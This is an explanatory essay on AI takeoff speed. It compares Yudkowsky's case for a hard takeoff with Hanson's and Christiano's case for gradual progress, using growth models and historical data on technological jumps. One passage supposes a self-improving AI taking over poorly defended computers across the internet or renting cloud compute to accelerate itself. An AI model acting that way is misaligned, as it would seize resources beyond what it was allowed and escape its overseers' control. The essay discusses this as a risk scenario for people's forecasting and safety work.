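# Hard takeoff or gradual progress: how to estimate the time from an AI system's first self-improvement to superhuman capability

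## What is being timed, and between which two points?

*Takeoff* is the period between an AI system's first useful contribution to its own improvement and the arrival of clearly superhuman capability. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Writers now use the term *recursive self-improvement* for the process in which AI improves AI and each improved system makes the next improvement easier or faster.

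*Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore, 2011) observes that Good's passage concerns the start of the explosion much more than its speed or its end. Later writers have made very different guesses about how long the explosion would take. Some expect a *hard takeoff* lasting days to months, too short for institutions to respond. Others expect gradual progress over years or decades, in which people see each step and put it to use before the next one arrives. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of one long-running debate on the subject, the slower the takeoff a person expects, the less that person should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies.

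The length of a takeoff is undefined until someone specifies when it starts and ends, and people have put both points in very different places. Their disagreement is therefore only partly about how long a takeoff would last.

### What goes into AI progress

To say when AI begins to contribute to AI, one has to know what there is to contribute to. AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, draws on a few inputs:

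- Software covers the algorithms that train a system, and also the techniques that developers apply after the main training run or while the system is working.
- Data is the material a system learns from, including "synthetic" data that other AI systems generate.
- Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into a training run, so in practice it depends on how many chips a company has, how good they are and how long it runs them.
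- Experiments are the trial runs that tell researchers which ideas work. They need compute as well, often a great deal of it.

AI research also requires labour. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from the AI Futures Project, splits this labour into coding, which gets experiments built and running, and "research taste", which is the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The split matters when choosing a starting point, because AI may take over the coding well before it has any research taste.

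Forecasters usually combine software and training compute by multiplication:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

A company that triples the efficiency of its software and doubles its training compute gets the effect of six times as much compute. Data is harder to include in this calculation. The AI Futures model assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, guesses that modeling data properly would push his dates a bit later.

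AI can feed back into these inputs by several routes, which differ a lot in speed. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three of these feedback loops, and they expect AI to automate software work first. In the software loop, which for them includes data, AI writes better software that produces better AI. The main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading system, and improvements made after training take much less time. The second loop, designing better chips, takes many months because factories have to adopt a new technology and then produce a useful number of chips. The third, building more chip factories, takes years. So when one person talks of months and another of years, they may have different loops in mind.

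### Where the clock could start

The earliest defensible start is the moment when AI gives researchers useful help, which has already passed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports on a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and concluded in November 2026 that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the factor of two, but any speedup from AI would be enough to show that this starting point has passed.

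A later starting point is when AI writes the code, but that needs careful definition. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's claim that Claude had written 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase. That figure doesn't cover who decided what the code should do or who checked it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a stricter milestone, the "automated coder", which AI reaches when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. Even then, the company could still benefit a good deal from having both.

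The latest starting point is the full automation of research. Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel say in their essay that the explosion begins when a sufficiently qualified artificial general intelligence (a system with the whole range of human intellectual abilities) "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. A machine that could manage a household would not qualify. They argue that until AI can do the research itself, the depth and speed of human thought still limit the pace, and the result is "growth as usual". They deliberately exclude the whole build-up from the interval.

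Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, named the two ends of this range in November 2026. *Weak recursion* occurs when a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. This is the historical norm. For example, smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for further railways. *Strong recursion* would mean that a technology could autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. He suspects that human researchers specified many of the tasks on which Anthropic's models improved, under objectives that human managers had set. He adds that AI companies have enormously increased the compute they use to run AI systems for their own R&D, so the loop is driven by capital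 as well as cleverness.

Ball's distinction is useful, but neither kind of recursion gives a good starting point. Weak recursion has no clear beginning, since programmers have used software to write software for decades. Strong recursion is clearly defined, but companies will probably hand over decisions to AI a few at a time, and it is hard to say which handover would count. Salvaggio also raises the question of what "self" refers to. When Claude writes code that helps produce the next Claude, what improves itself is arguably a company, of which the model is one part, along with staff, chips and money.

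Davidson and colleagues propose measuring the handover from human to AI researchers as a period rather than a single moment. They compare how much faster AI progress would go if a company had 1% more human researchers with how much faster it would go with 1% more AI researchers. The transition begins when the AI effect first exceeds a tenth of the human effect, and ends when it exceeds nine tenths. They say that these thresholds are arbitrary, and that for any such choice the transition could take anywhere from months to decades.

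### Where it could stop

The finishing points vary even more than the starting points. The earliest is the *superhuman AI researcher*. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This test covers only AI research, so a system could pass it and still be poor at legal work.

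The same group's next milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. The group currently dates both this milestone and the previous one to within the next few years. The next milestone in the AI Futures model is artificial superintelligence, where the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This ratio is less precise than it sounds, because nobody has a scale for measuring either gap.

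Loosemore and Goertzel set a much higher endpoint, 100 to 1,000 times the human level, measured as a rate of discovery. If the factor of 1,000 came entirely from speed of thought, an AI could do nearly three years of human thinking in a day, and they imagine one that starts the day with school physics and ends it with the theory of relativity. They would call even a century-long ascent to that level "an explosion of sorts", because the world would be very different for the rest of history. Someone can therefore believe in an intelligence explosion without having a view on hard takeoff.

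The superhuman AI researcher appears on both lists. It is a natural end point for someone who starts timing at AI assistance. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* begins its final stage, titled "the intelligence explosion", at the same milestone.

### One history, two clocks

Suppose that events run as in the table below. The months are pure invention; only the subtraction matters.

| Month | Event | Clock started at AI assistance | Clock started at full automation of research |
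|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI first gives researchers useful help | 0 | not yet running |
| 24 | Automated coder | 24 months | not yet running |
| 36 | Superhuman AI researcher | 36 months | 0 |
| 40 | AI beats top experts at all desk work | 40 months | 4 months |
| 54 | AI reaches 100 times human level | 54 months | 18 months |

Two people agree on every date in this history, and both stop the clock when AI beats the top experts. One starts the clock at assistance, counts 40 months with several visible steps along the way, and calls it gradual progress. The other starts later, counts four months, and calls it a hard takeoff. If the second person then decides that only 100 times human level is clearly superhuman, the four months become 18, and the label "hard" seems less apt.

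Published figures use different start and end points. An earlier model by Tom Davidson estimates the time from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them. The AI Futures forecasters give the time from automated coder to superintelligence. People tend to compare the two results even though they cover different intervals.

### Fast, slow and smooth

Even with both endpoints fixed, "fast" and "slow" need a scale. The most familiar one comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, where takeoff runs from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. According to AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, Bostrom classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A takeoff of several weeks falls between the fast and moderate classes. A hard takeoff of days to months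 covers the upper end of Bostrom's fast class and the lower end of his moderate one, while a three-year takeoff is moderate on his scale and gradual in the two-way split between hard and gradual. AI Impacts also says that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on world output rather than intelligence. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This is much faster than many people imagine when they hear "slow takeoff". Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, whereas an economy that grows at 3% a year needs more than 23 years to double.

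The test can count a takeoff as slow even when AI's economic effect arrives suddenly. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could develop slowly as a technology yet have no major effect on the economy until it is nearly transformative, when output would rise sharply with little warning. A commenter's reply gives an example in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and its output triples every year. In the year AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output, total output doubles from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was only about 1% of human output. If human output was growing at 3% a year, the total was then about 90, so it more than doubled over the next four years. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although AI went from about 1% of human output to 300% in five years. If AI output grew much faster than that, the takeoff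 would count as fast.

A more basic objection is that economic output may be the wrong thing to measure. A company could lose control of its systems, or gain a decisive lead over everyone else, while the world economy was still growing at its usual rate. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* calls economic growth overrated as a measure for similar reasons. The test is probably still useful as a record of what people lived through, but it could come too late to serve as a warning.

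People also confuse speed with continuity. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group, which it labels "fast takeoff", with a continuous and distributed acceleration. This contrast combines pace, smoothness and the number of people involved, which can vary independently. A system whose ability doubles every month, on some measure, reaches 4,096 times its starting level after a year without ever making a jump. A single insight could also produce a sharp jump followed by ten years of very little progress. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* distinguishes "slow" from "continuous" for this reason, and notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, usually says only "slow" when he probably means both.

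Whether a takeoff is smooth also depends on what one plots. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" and has long argued with Christiano about this, replies that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once people know which metric to plot, but not to anyone living through it. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson asks a version of the question that doesn't require a graph, which is whether human-level AI will be "a bolt from the blue" or whether AI that is nearly as capable will exist many years earlier.

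## Why might the step to superhuman capability take days or months?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the most detailed case for a hard takeoff, much of it in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their blog posts, in which "foom" means an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep doing so in private until it can dominate most industries. He doubted that investors should believe such a plan, because the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had already tried something similar. In the 1960s Engelbart's team built computer tools to help it build better ones, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But in the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the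 team broke up. Yudkowsky therefore had to explain why a self-improving AI would do better.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) argues that people have long reinvested the gains from farming, science and computers, but have never been able to use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains, whereas an AI could use its gains to improve whatever does its thinking.

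The central quantity in the 2013 paper is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking power results when a mind uses its thinking power to build better minds. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. It grows exponentially if k is above one and dies away if k is below one. Fermi's reactor ran at k = 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he isn't arguing by analogy, but the example distinguishes how much each round of reinvestment returns from how long the round takes. People tend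 to confuse the two, and a hard takeoff requires both good returns and short rounds.

The full argument has five premises:

1. AI can do AI research at least as well as the people who built it.
2. It can do this research much faster than people can, on hardware that already exists or that it can get quickly.
3. There is a lot of room above the human level, and the range between ordinary and brilliant humans is a narrow band on the scale.
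4. The need for experiments and experience doesn't hold the AI to a human pace.
5. Returns do not shrink faster than ability grows.

Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence could quickly turn thought into physical power, for instance by working out how proteins fold and ordering custom-made ones from a laboratory. This would matter a great deal, but it would happen after the takeoff. He allows for "months or years, or days or seconds" between the start of sustained self-improvement and superintelligence. He thinks very slow paths hardly matter, because a project that starts later will overtake one that needs centuries.

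### Doing the research

I. J. Good treated the first premise as obvious, but in *Hard Takeoff*, his main post on the subject in the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky expects "the real FOOM" only once an AI understands AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook. Being able to edit its own code isn't enough. One commenter replied that this might give people years or decades of warning, since they would be adding skills to the AI one at a time until it reached that point.

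The commenter was right at least that AI will help with research before it can do the research on its own. The hard-takeoff argument is therefore about the last part of a takeoff, after AI can work on its own.

### Speed, copies and spare hardware

Neurons fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes from figures like these that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours. At that speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and 2,400 years of thinking would take about 21 hours. This is only an upper range of what is possible, and he grants that the first advanced AI might think more slowly than a person even while using a large share of the world's computing power. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a main driver and thought better algorithms would matter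 more.

We can be more confident about copying. A company can copy a trained AI as many times as it has chips to run it, whereas a human scientist needs many years of schooling, sleeps every night and can pass on knowledge only by talking and writing. Hanson based his picture of the future on copied minds, but Yudkowsky thought this left out the most important gains. He argued that adding people is a poor substitute for better minds, and his favourite example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov played "the World". More than 50,000 people took part at some point, with about 5,000 voting on a typical move, and Kasparov won after four months. One chess game against mostly much weaker players is limited evidence about research, but it illustrates how badly people can combine their thinking through an online vote.

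Spare hardware could make the start of a takeoff abrupt. *Hard Takeoff* describes an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out its planned improvements. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents a bigger cloud. Yudkowsky supposes that 10,000 times as much computing power might make it only ten times faster at improving itself. The fifty years would then become five, which is still not a hard takeoff. But every later improvement would also run on 10,000 times as much hardware and so have a larger effect, which could make self-improvement sustain itself where it would otherwise have died out.

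This premise was stronger in 2008, when Yudkowsky wrote that hardware had "run so far ahead of AI theory" that nobody knew how to use it for thinking. AI companies have since found a use for it, and if they already devote as much compute to AI-assisted research as Dean Ball says, there won't be much idle hardware for a new system to use. Better software can still free up hardware. A company that halves the compute its AI needs can run twice as many copies on the same chips, without waiting for more to be made. Yudkowsky also points out that an AI running poor algorithms on a huge amount of hardware has more to gain from better algorithms, so a large and expensive first system wouldn't guarantee a slow takeoff. He says he is generally uncertain about this.

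### The human range and the chimpanzee

If all human researchers are close together on the scale of ability, an AI that reached the level of a mediocre one and kept improving would soon pass the best. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a biological reason to think they are. Suppose a new mental ability required ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too rare for natural selection to have much effect. Complex mental machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a species, and Einstein had the same kind of brain as everyone else, with small variations.

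That is a good argument that human brains share a design, but it doesn't tell us how long an AI would take to cross the range. Chess programs took decades to get from amateur play to beating the world champion. The MIRI reply uses AlphaGo Zero as its example instead. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself and went far beyond the best humans in three days. But Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Ideas in AI research are much harder to score. Yudkowsky also accepts that the recent rapid gains in Go involved nothing like an AI redesigning itself.

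The claim that intelligence can exceed the human level seems safer. Yudkowsky notes that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and that we play chess with visual systems that evolved for spotting tigers. Nobody has given a reason that building intelligence should suddenly become much harder just past the human level.

What happened just below that level is more disputed. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have been to the Moon. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that a mind can become far more powerful "once the last gear is added", but he calls it only a light suggestion, since several million years is enough time for many changes to add up. In another of his 2008 posts, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he attributes the gap to "a whole bag of design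 improvements", each of which led to others.

Paul Christiano replies that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness doesn't show that a slightly worse version of a human has to be useless. Evolution smoothly improves whatever it selects for, while other abilities can change abruptly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so it should grow more steadily. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this reply into two claims that we can check separately. The first is that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had selected for culture all along, and the second is that developers will keep optimising for whatever makes their systems capable.

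Yudkowsky replies in a written discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that chimpanzees are useless because they aren't general. Evolution selected human ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain could also handle nuclear physics. He concludes that a few genetic changes must be able to open up a huge number of new abilities at once. In his view, Christiano shows that AI could go differently, then treats smooth progress as if it were the default.

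The human case shows that small changes to a mind can have very wide effects. Christiano's reply leaves that possibility open but weakens the inference that AI will work the same way. Yudkowsky agrees that we should expect the curve to look "at least somewhat different" when people are optimising for generality. He also concedes that gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by many small corrections, somewhat favours the more gradual path. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further and rejects the whole inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

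Yudkowsky discusses another possible explanation for the gap, which is that humans got to the Moon mainly because they can accumulate knowledge across generations, and less because of their individual brains. Crossing the threshold to that ability would be a one-time gain that a smarter AI couldn't repeat. He answers that a species as young as ours is unlikely to be 99% of the way over such a threshold, and that minds able to copy skills directly to one another would be much further over it than we are. His answer is plausible, but neither side can measure how far over the threshold we are.

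### Chollet and the environment

François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" that intelligence belongs to a whole system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A better brain alone therefore achieves little, just as a faster conveyor belt doesn't speed up a factory if everything else stays the same. He said that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago couldn't have done much with that brilliance, and that exceptionally clever people today don't take over the world. In his view, self-improvement happens at the level of civilisation, and has been happening for a long time.

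Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance on average across all possible problems. MIRI replied that the real world isn't a random draw from all possible problems, and that some methods work in far more environments than others. This is why a brain that evolved on Earth still functions on the Moon. For example, a rule can predict coin tosses using only the results so far. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it puts the chance of heads on the next toss at about two-thirds. The rule would do equally well with a coin biased the other way, and loses very little if the coin is fair.

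Yudkowsky agrees with Chollet that a mind needs some experience of its environment, but not that it must need a lot. If an AI took three days to learn to control an octopus's body, Chollet's principle would hold but make no practical difference. We also can't learn much about the limits of intelligence from clever people, since nobody has had a brain a hundred times larger than normal.

Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. In reply, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine AI researchers thinking a thousand times faster, while the computers they use for experiments stayed at the same speed. He guessed, without deriving the figure, that progress might go 50 times faster. At that rate, ten years of ordinary progress would take about 73 days. If progress went only five times faster, the same work would take two years, so the timescale depends heavily on his guess.

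Yudkowsky judges whether thinking limits a field by whether its equipment sits idle while researchers sleep. Most laboratories close at night, which suggests that researchers are the scarce resource. Astronomers and particle physicists schedule every minute on their instruments, so thinking faster might not speed up their research. AI research probably falls between the two, since training runs continue after the researchers go home. The environment premise is therefore less certain for experiments that use a lot of compute than for work that needs only reasoning or small tests.

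### The returns

Suppose that AI can do the research, think quickly, go well beyond us and avoid long waits for experiments. Whether it then takes off depends on how hard each further improvement is to find. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* puts this in one relation:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. Suppose the AI now does nearly all the work on itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence I and equals cI, where c is a constant.

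If recalcitrance is a constant, k, then

dI/dt = (c/k) × I

A system twice as intelligent improves twice as fast, so intelligence grows exponentially. Starting from I₀, it reaches I₀ × e^(ct/k) after time t, and every doubling takes the same time.

Now suppose that recalcitrance falls in proportion to intelligence, so that it equals k/I. Then

dI/dt = (c/k) × I²

and the solution is

I = I₀ ÷ (1 − cI₀t/k)

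The denominator of this fraction reaches zero when t = k/(cI₀), so intelligence grows without limit in a finite time. If that time is one year, the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months and the third about six weeks. Intelligence can't actually become infinite, so the formula must fail at some point, but the AI could be far beyond human level before it does.

Yudkowsky gives an example that has the same form as the assumption of falling recalcitrance. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, then engineers who run on those computers would need 18 months for the first doubling, nine for the second and four and a half for the third, and would reach infinite speed after 36 months. This only requires that a given amount of thinking always produces the same percentage gain in speed. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, but he thinks progress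 would clearly be faster than with human engineers.

Recalcitrance can also rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, so intelligence grows linearly and each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If recalcitrance rises faster than intelligence, progress slows however intelligent the AI becomes. In the extreme case, which Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the work. A million units of work might then yield six units of improvement, and reinvesting those six would add almost nothing.

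Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out is the fossil record. He gives about 3.2 million years for the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million years from there to modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to achieve than the last, the second step should have taken much longer. Brain size supports the same conclusion. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so if further thinking had stopped being useful, brains should have shrunk as neural design improved, but they grew. Natural selection may have concentrated on brains in the later period, so that the shorter interval contained more selection for intelligence. Yudkowsky considers this objection and still finds little room for diminishing returns. However, this evidence concerns brains and blind mutation, and engineers working on neural networks could face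 quite different returns.

Human research offers less support for such a fast step. Chollet pointed out that physics didn't advance more between 1950 and 2000 than between 1900 and 1950, and in the MIRI reply Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear. He blames human bureaucracies, which a single AI wouldn't have. Bureaucracy may be part of the reason, but if many more scientists produce about the same progress, diminishing returns are at least as plausible an explanation.

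Efficiency gains may also have a ceiling. *Why AI may not foom* observes that a program running at 25% of the best possible efficiency can double its efficiency only twice. This is true for a program with a fixed task, but for AI as a whole, nobody knows how far current software is from the best possible, and a new method can completely change the returns on further effort. *Hard Takeoff* gives an example from chess, where programs that search through moves need exponentially more computing time for steady gains in rating, while people seem to get steady gains from steady study. Yudkowsky attributes this to people learning the regularities of the game, so that they don't have to search it move by move.

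Yudkowsky also gave an argument meant to avoid measuring returns. He wrote that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out or explode, and that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would make it slow and smooth. A commenter called this a false dichotomy, because exponential growth can happen at any rate, with no dividing line between fast and slow, so the rate has to be estimated. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans find manageable are a tiny part of all possible speeds, so an AI is unlikely to land there by chance. Another commenter pointed out that people do the early work on an AI, so its progress starts at a human pace rather than one set by chance, and something then has to accelerate it.

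The argument therefore depends most on its last premise, that returns do not shrink faster than ability grows. That premise is necessary but not sufficient, because if returns shrink exactly as fast as ability grows, progress is only linear. A takeoff of days or months also needs either a rapid start or returns high enough that each doubling of ability takes less time than the last.

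## Why might it take years?

Most people who expect a takeoff to last years agree that AI could eventually improve itself very quickly. Unlike Yudkowsky, they expect weaker systems to have already sped up research and changed the economy by then, so the final stretch would continue changes that are well under way.

### Hanson's case

Robin Hanson doubted UberTool because he thought a capable mind depends on a great many small pieces of knowledge. He argued in the 2008 debate that no single insight into how to think can replace them. An AI with a better core algorithm would still have to collect these pieces, which takes time.

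Hanson also argued that a team rarely keeps a good method to itself for long, because companies copy one another's products, hire one another's staff and buy what they can't make themselves. To outgrow the rest of the world in private, a project would have to improve faster than everyone else combined, and he saw no precedent for that. The world economy does keep improving its own tools. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his position, gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways over many decades, without any single moment when industrialisation happened.

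Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain copying. Yudkowsky thinks events have refuted other parts of Hanson's view as well. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could do many different tasks after training only to predict text, which seems to count against the idea that each ability needs its own specialised knowledge. However, GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so arguably it did need many small pieces of knowledge, and its developers had found an easy way to supply them.

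The claim about leaks has held up better. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* describes how both companies reached gold-medal standard at the same International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school-age mathematicians. OpenAI announced its result just after the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind, which had used a somewhat different approach, announced its own on the following Monday. But leads can last longer where the work is hard to copy. Yudkowsky points out that the chipmaker TSMC has an advantage over rivals that invest billions, as Intel did before it. And a lead of a few months, which hardly matters in an industry that changes over years, could be decisive if the whole takeoff lasted only months. Leaks therefore make a runaway project less likely mainly if we already expect takeoff to be slow.

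### Christiano's case

Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* argues for gradual progress without relying on Hanson's theory of the mind. Its two main premises are that someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much. If both are true, annual economic growth won't rise from 3% to 3,000% without spending some time at 30%.

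Christiano supports this with an argument about investment. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would merely transform the world, and collected six months of enormous profits. Investors should therefore fund the weaker system first, if they can see the opportunity.

Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and researchers will use it. In his 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, he describes a system that makes people and AI together twice as good at AI research. It might then take six months for everything to become twice as fast again, and three months for the next doubling.

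Christiano argues that AI will overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, well before it can double its ability in ten seconds. He compares this with human culture, which overtook biological evolution when it became as fast as evolution, long before it was anything like infinitely fast. He would estimate the time left from that point by how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he puts at something like a year rather than weeks.

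Christiano expects AI to take over research bit by bit, so that people are adding only modestly to the output just before they stop contributing altogether. Going from a thousandth of an hour of human work per breakthrough to zero would then change very little. Research could speed up enormously if AI instead removed the need for 1,000 hours of human work per breakthrough all at once.

Yudkowsky could answer that no AI can do two-thirds of the work in groundbreaking research, because that requires a fully general mind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* responds with the example of laboratories where interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some problems. This description of laboratories seems right to me, but it doesn't tell us how long AI would spend at the intern's level.

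Christiano has put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third. He thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start using it. He would also move towards Yudkowsky's view if people had spent only $100 billion on AI research in total and then spent $1 trillion in a single year.

### How fast "slow" would be

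The longer version of Christiano's test for a slow takeoff also requires output to double over eight years before it first doubles over two. An economy that doubled in eight years, then four, then two, then one would grow sixteenfold in 15 years. At 3% a year, the same growth would take about 94 years.

Research could speed up even more abruptly. If successive doublings took 12 months, six months, three months and so on, all of them would fit into 24 months. The case for a hard takeoff rests on the same accelerating curve. Christiano differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting AI to be on this curve while doublings still take about a year, which is slow enough for people to see what is happening.

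*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In Tom Davidson's model, which the essay discusses, it takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

### How often technologies jump

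Christiano's premise that a slightly worse version comes first is about technology in general, so we can compare it with history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looks for cases where a technology suddenly jumped ahead of its past trend.

The researchers collected inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from other people. For each one they chose something measurable, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical figures. They measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a figure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump is 95 years.

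AI Impacts called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new figure to stand out. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps.

| Event | Date | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
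|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 2650 BC | Height of structures | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
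| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found that features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Six of the trends measured roughly how well a product did its main job, and none of those had a large jump. That fits Christiano's argument, because people put steady effort into what they care about most. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Nuclear weapons released vastly more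 energy per kilogram than other explosives, yet AI Impacts found no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

Some jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking liner in 1909, but early planes flew only hundreds of feet. Planes then improved steadily without affecting the transatlantic speed record. When one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, it crossed about four times as fast as the best ships. Grace observes that anyone watching the trends in rocket speed could plausibly have predicted the similar jump from ballistic missiles. So smooth progress in a technology can have sudden effects, as Yudkowsky says, but the people watching it may still get a warning.

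### What the base rate can tell us about AI

About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied had a large, robust jump, but it chose trends that seemed likely to have one, so the rate for similar technologies is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and guesses that a more thorough study would confirm about four of them as large and robust, though it suggests even four may be too many.

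The rate also depends on whether we count by time or by progress. In an average trend, large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress but happened only about once per thousand years. The 14% is the more useful figure for AI, because AI is making a lot of progress in a short time and the yearly rate would make a jump in the next decade sound too unlikely.

A jump in this sense is also different from a hard takeoff. If AI made ten years of progress in three months, AI Impacts' method would give a jump of 9.75 years, which is too small to count even as moderate. A company or government living through those three months would surely consider the change large.

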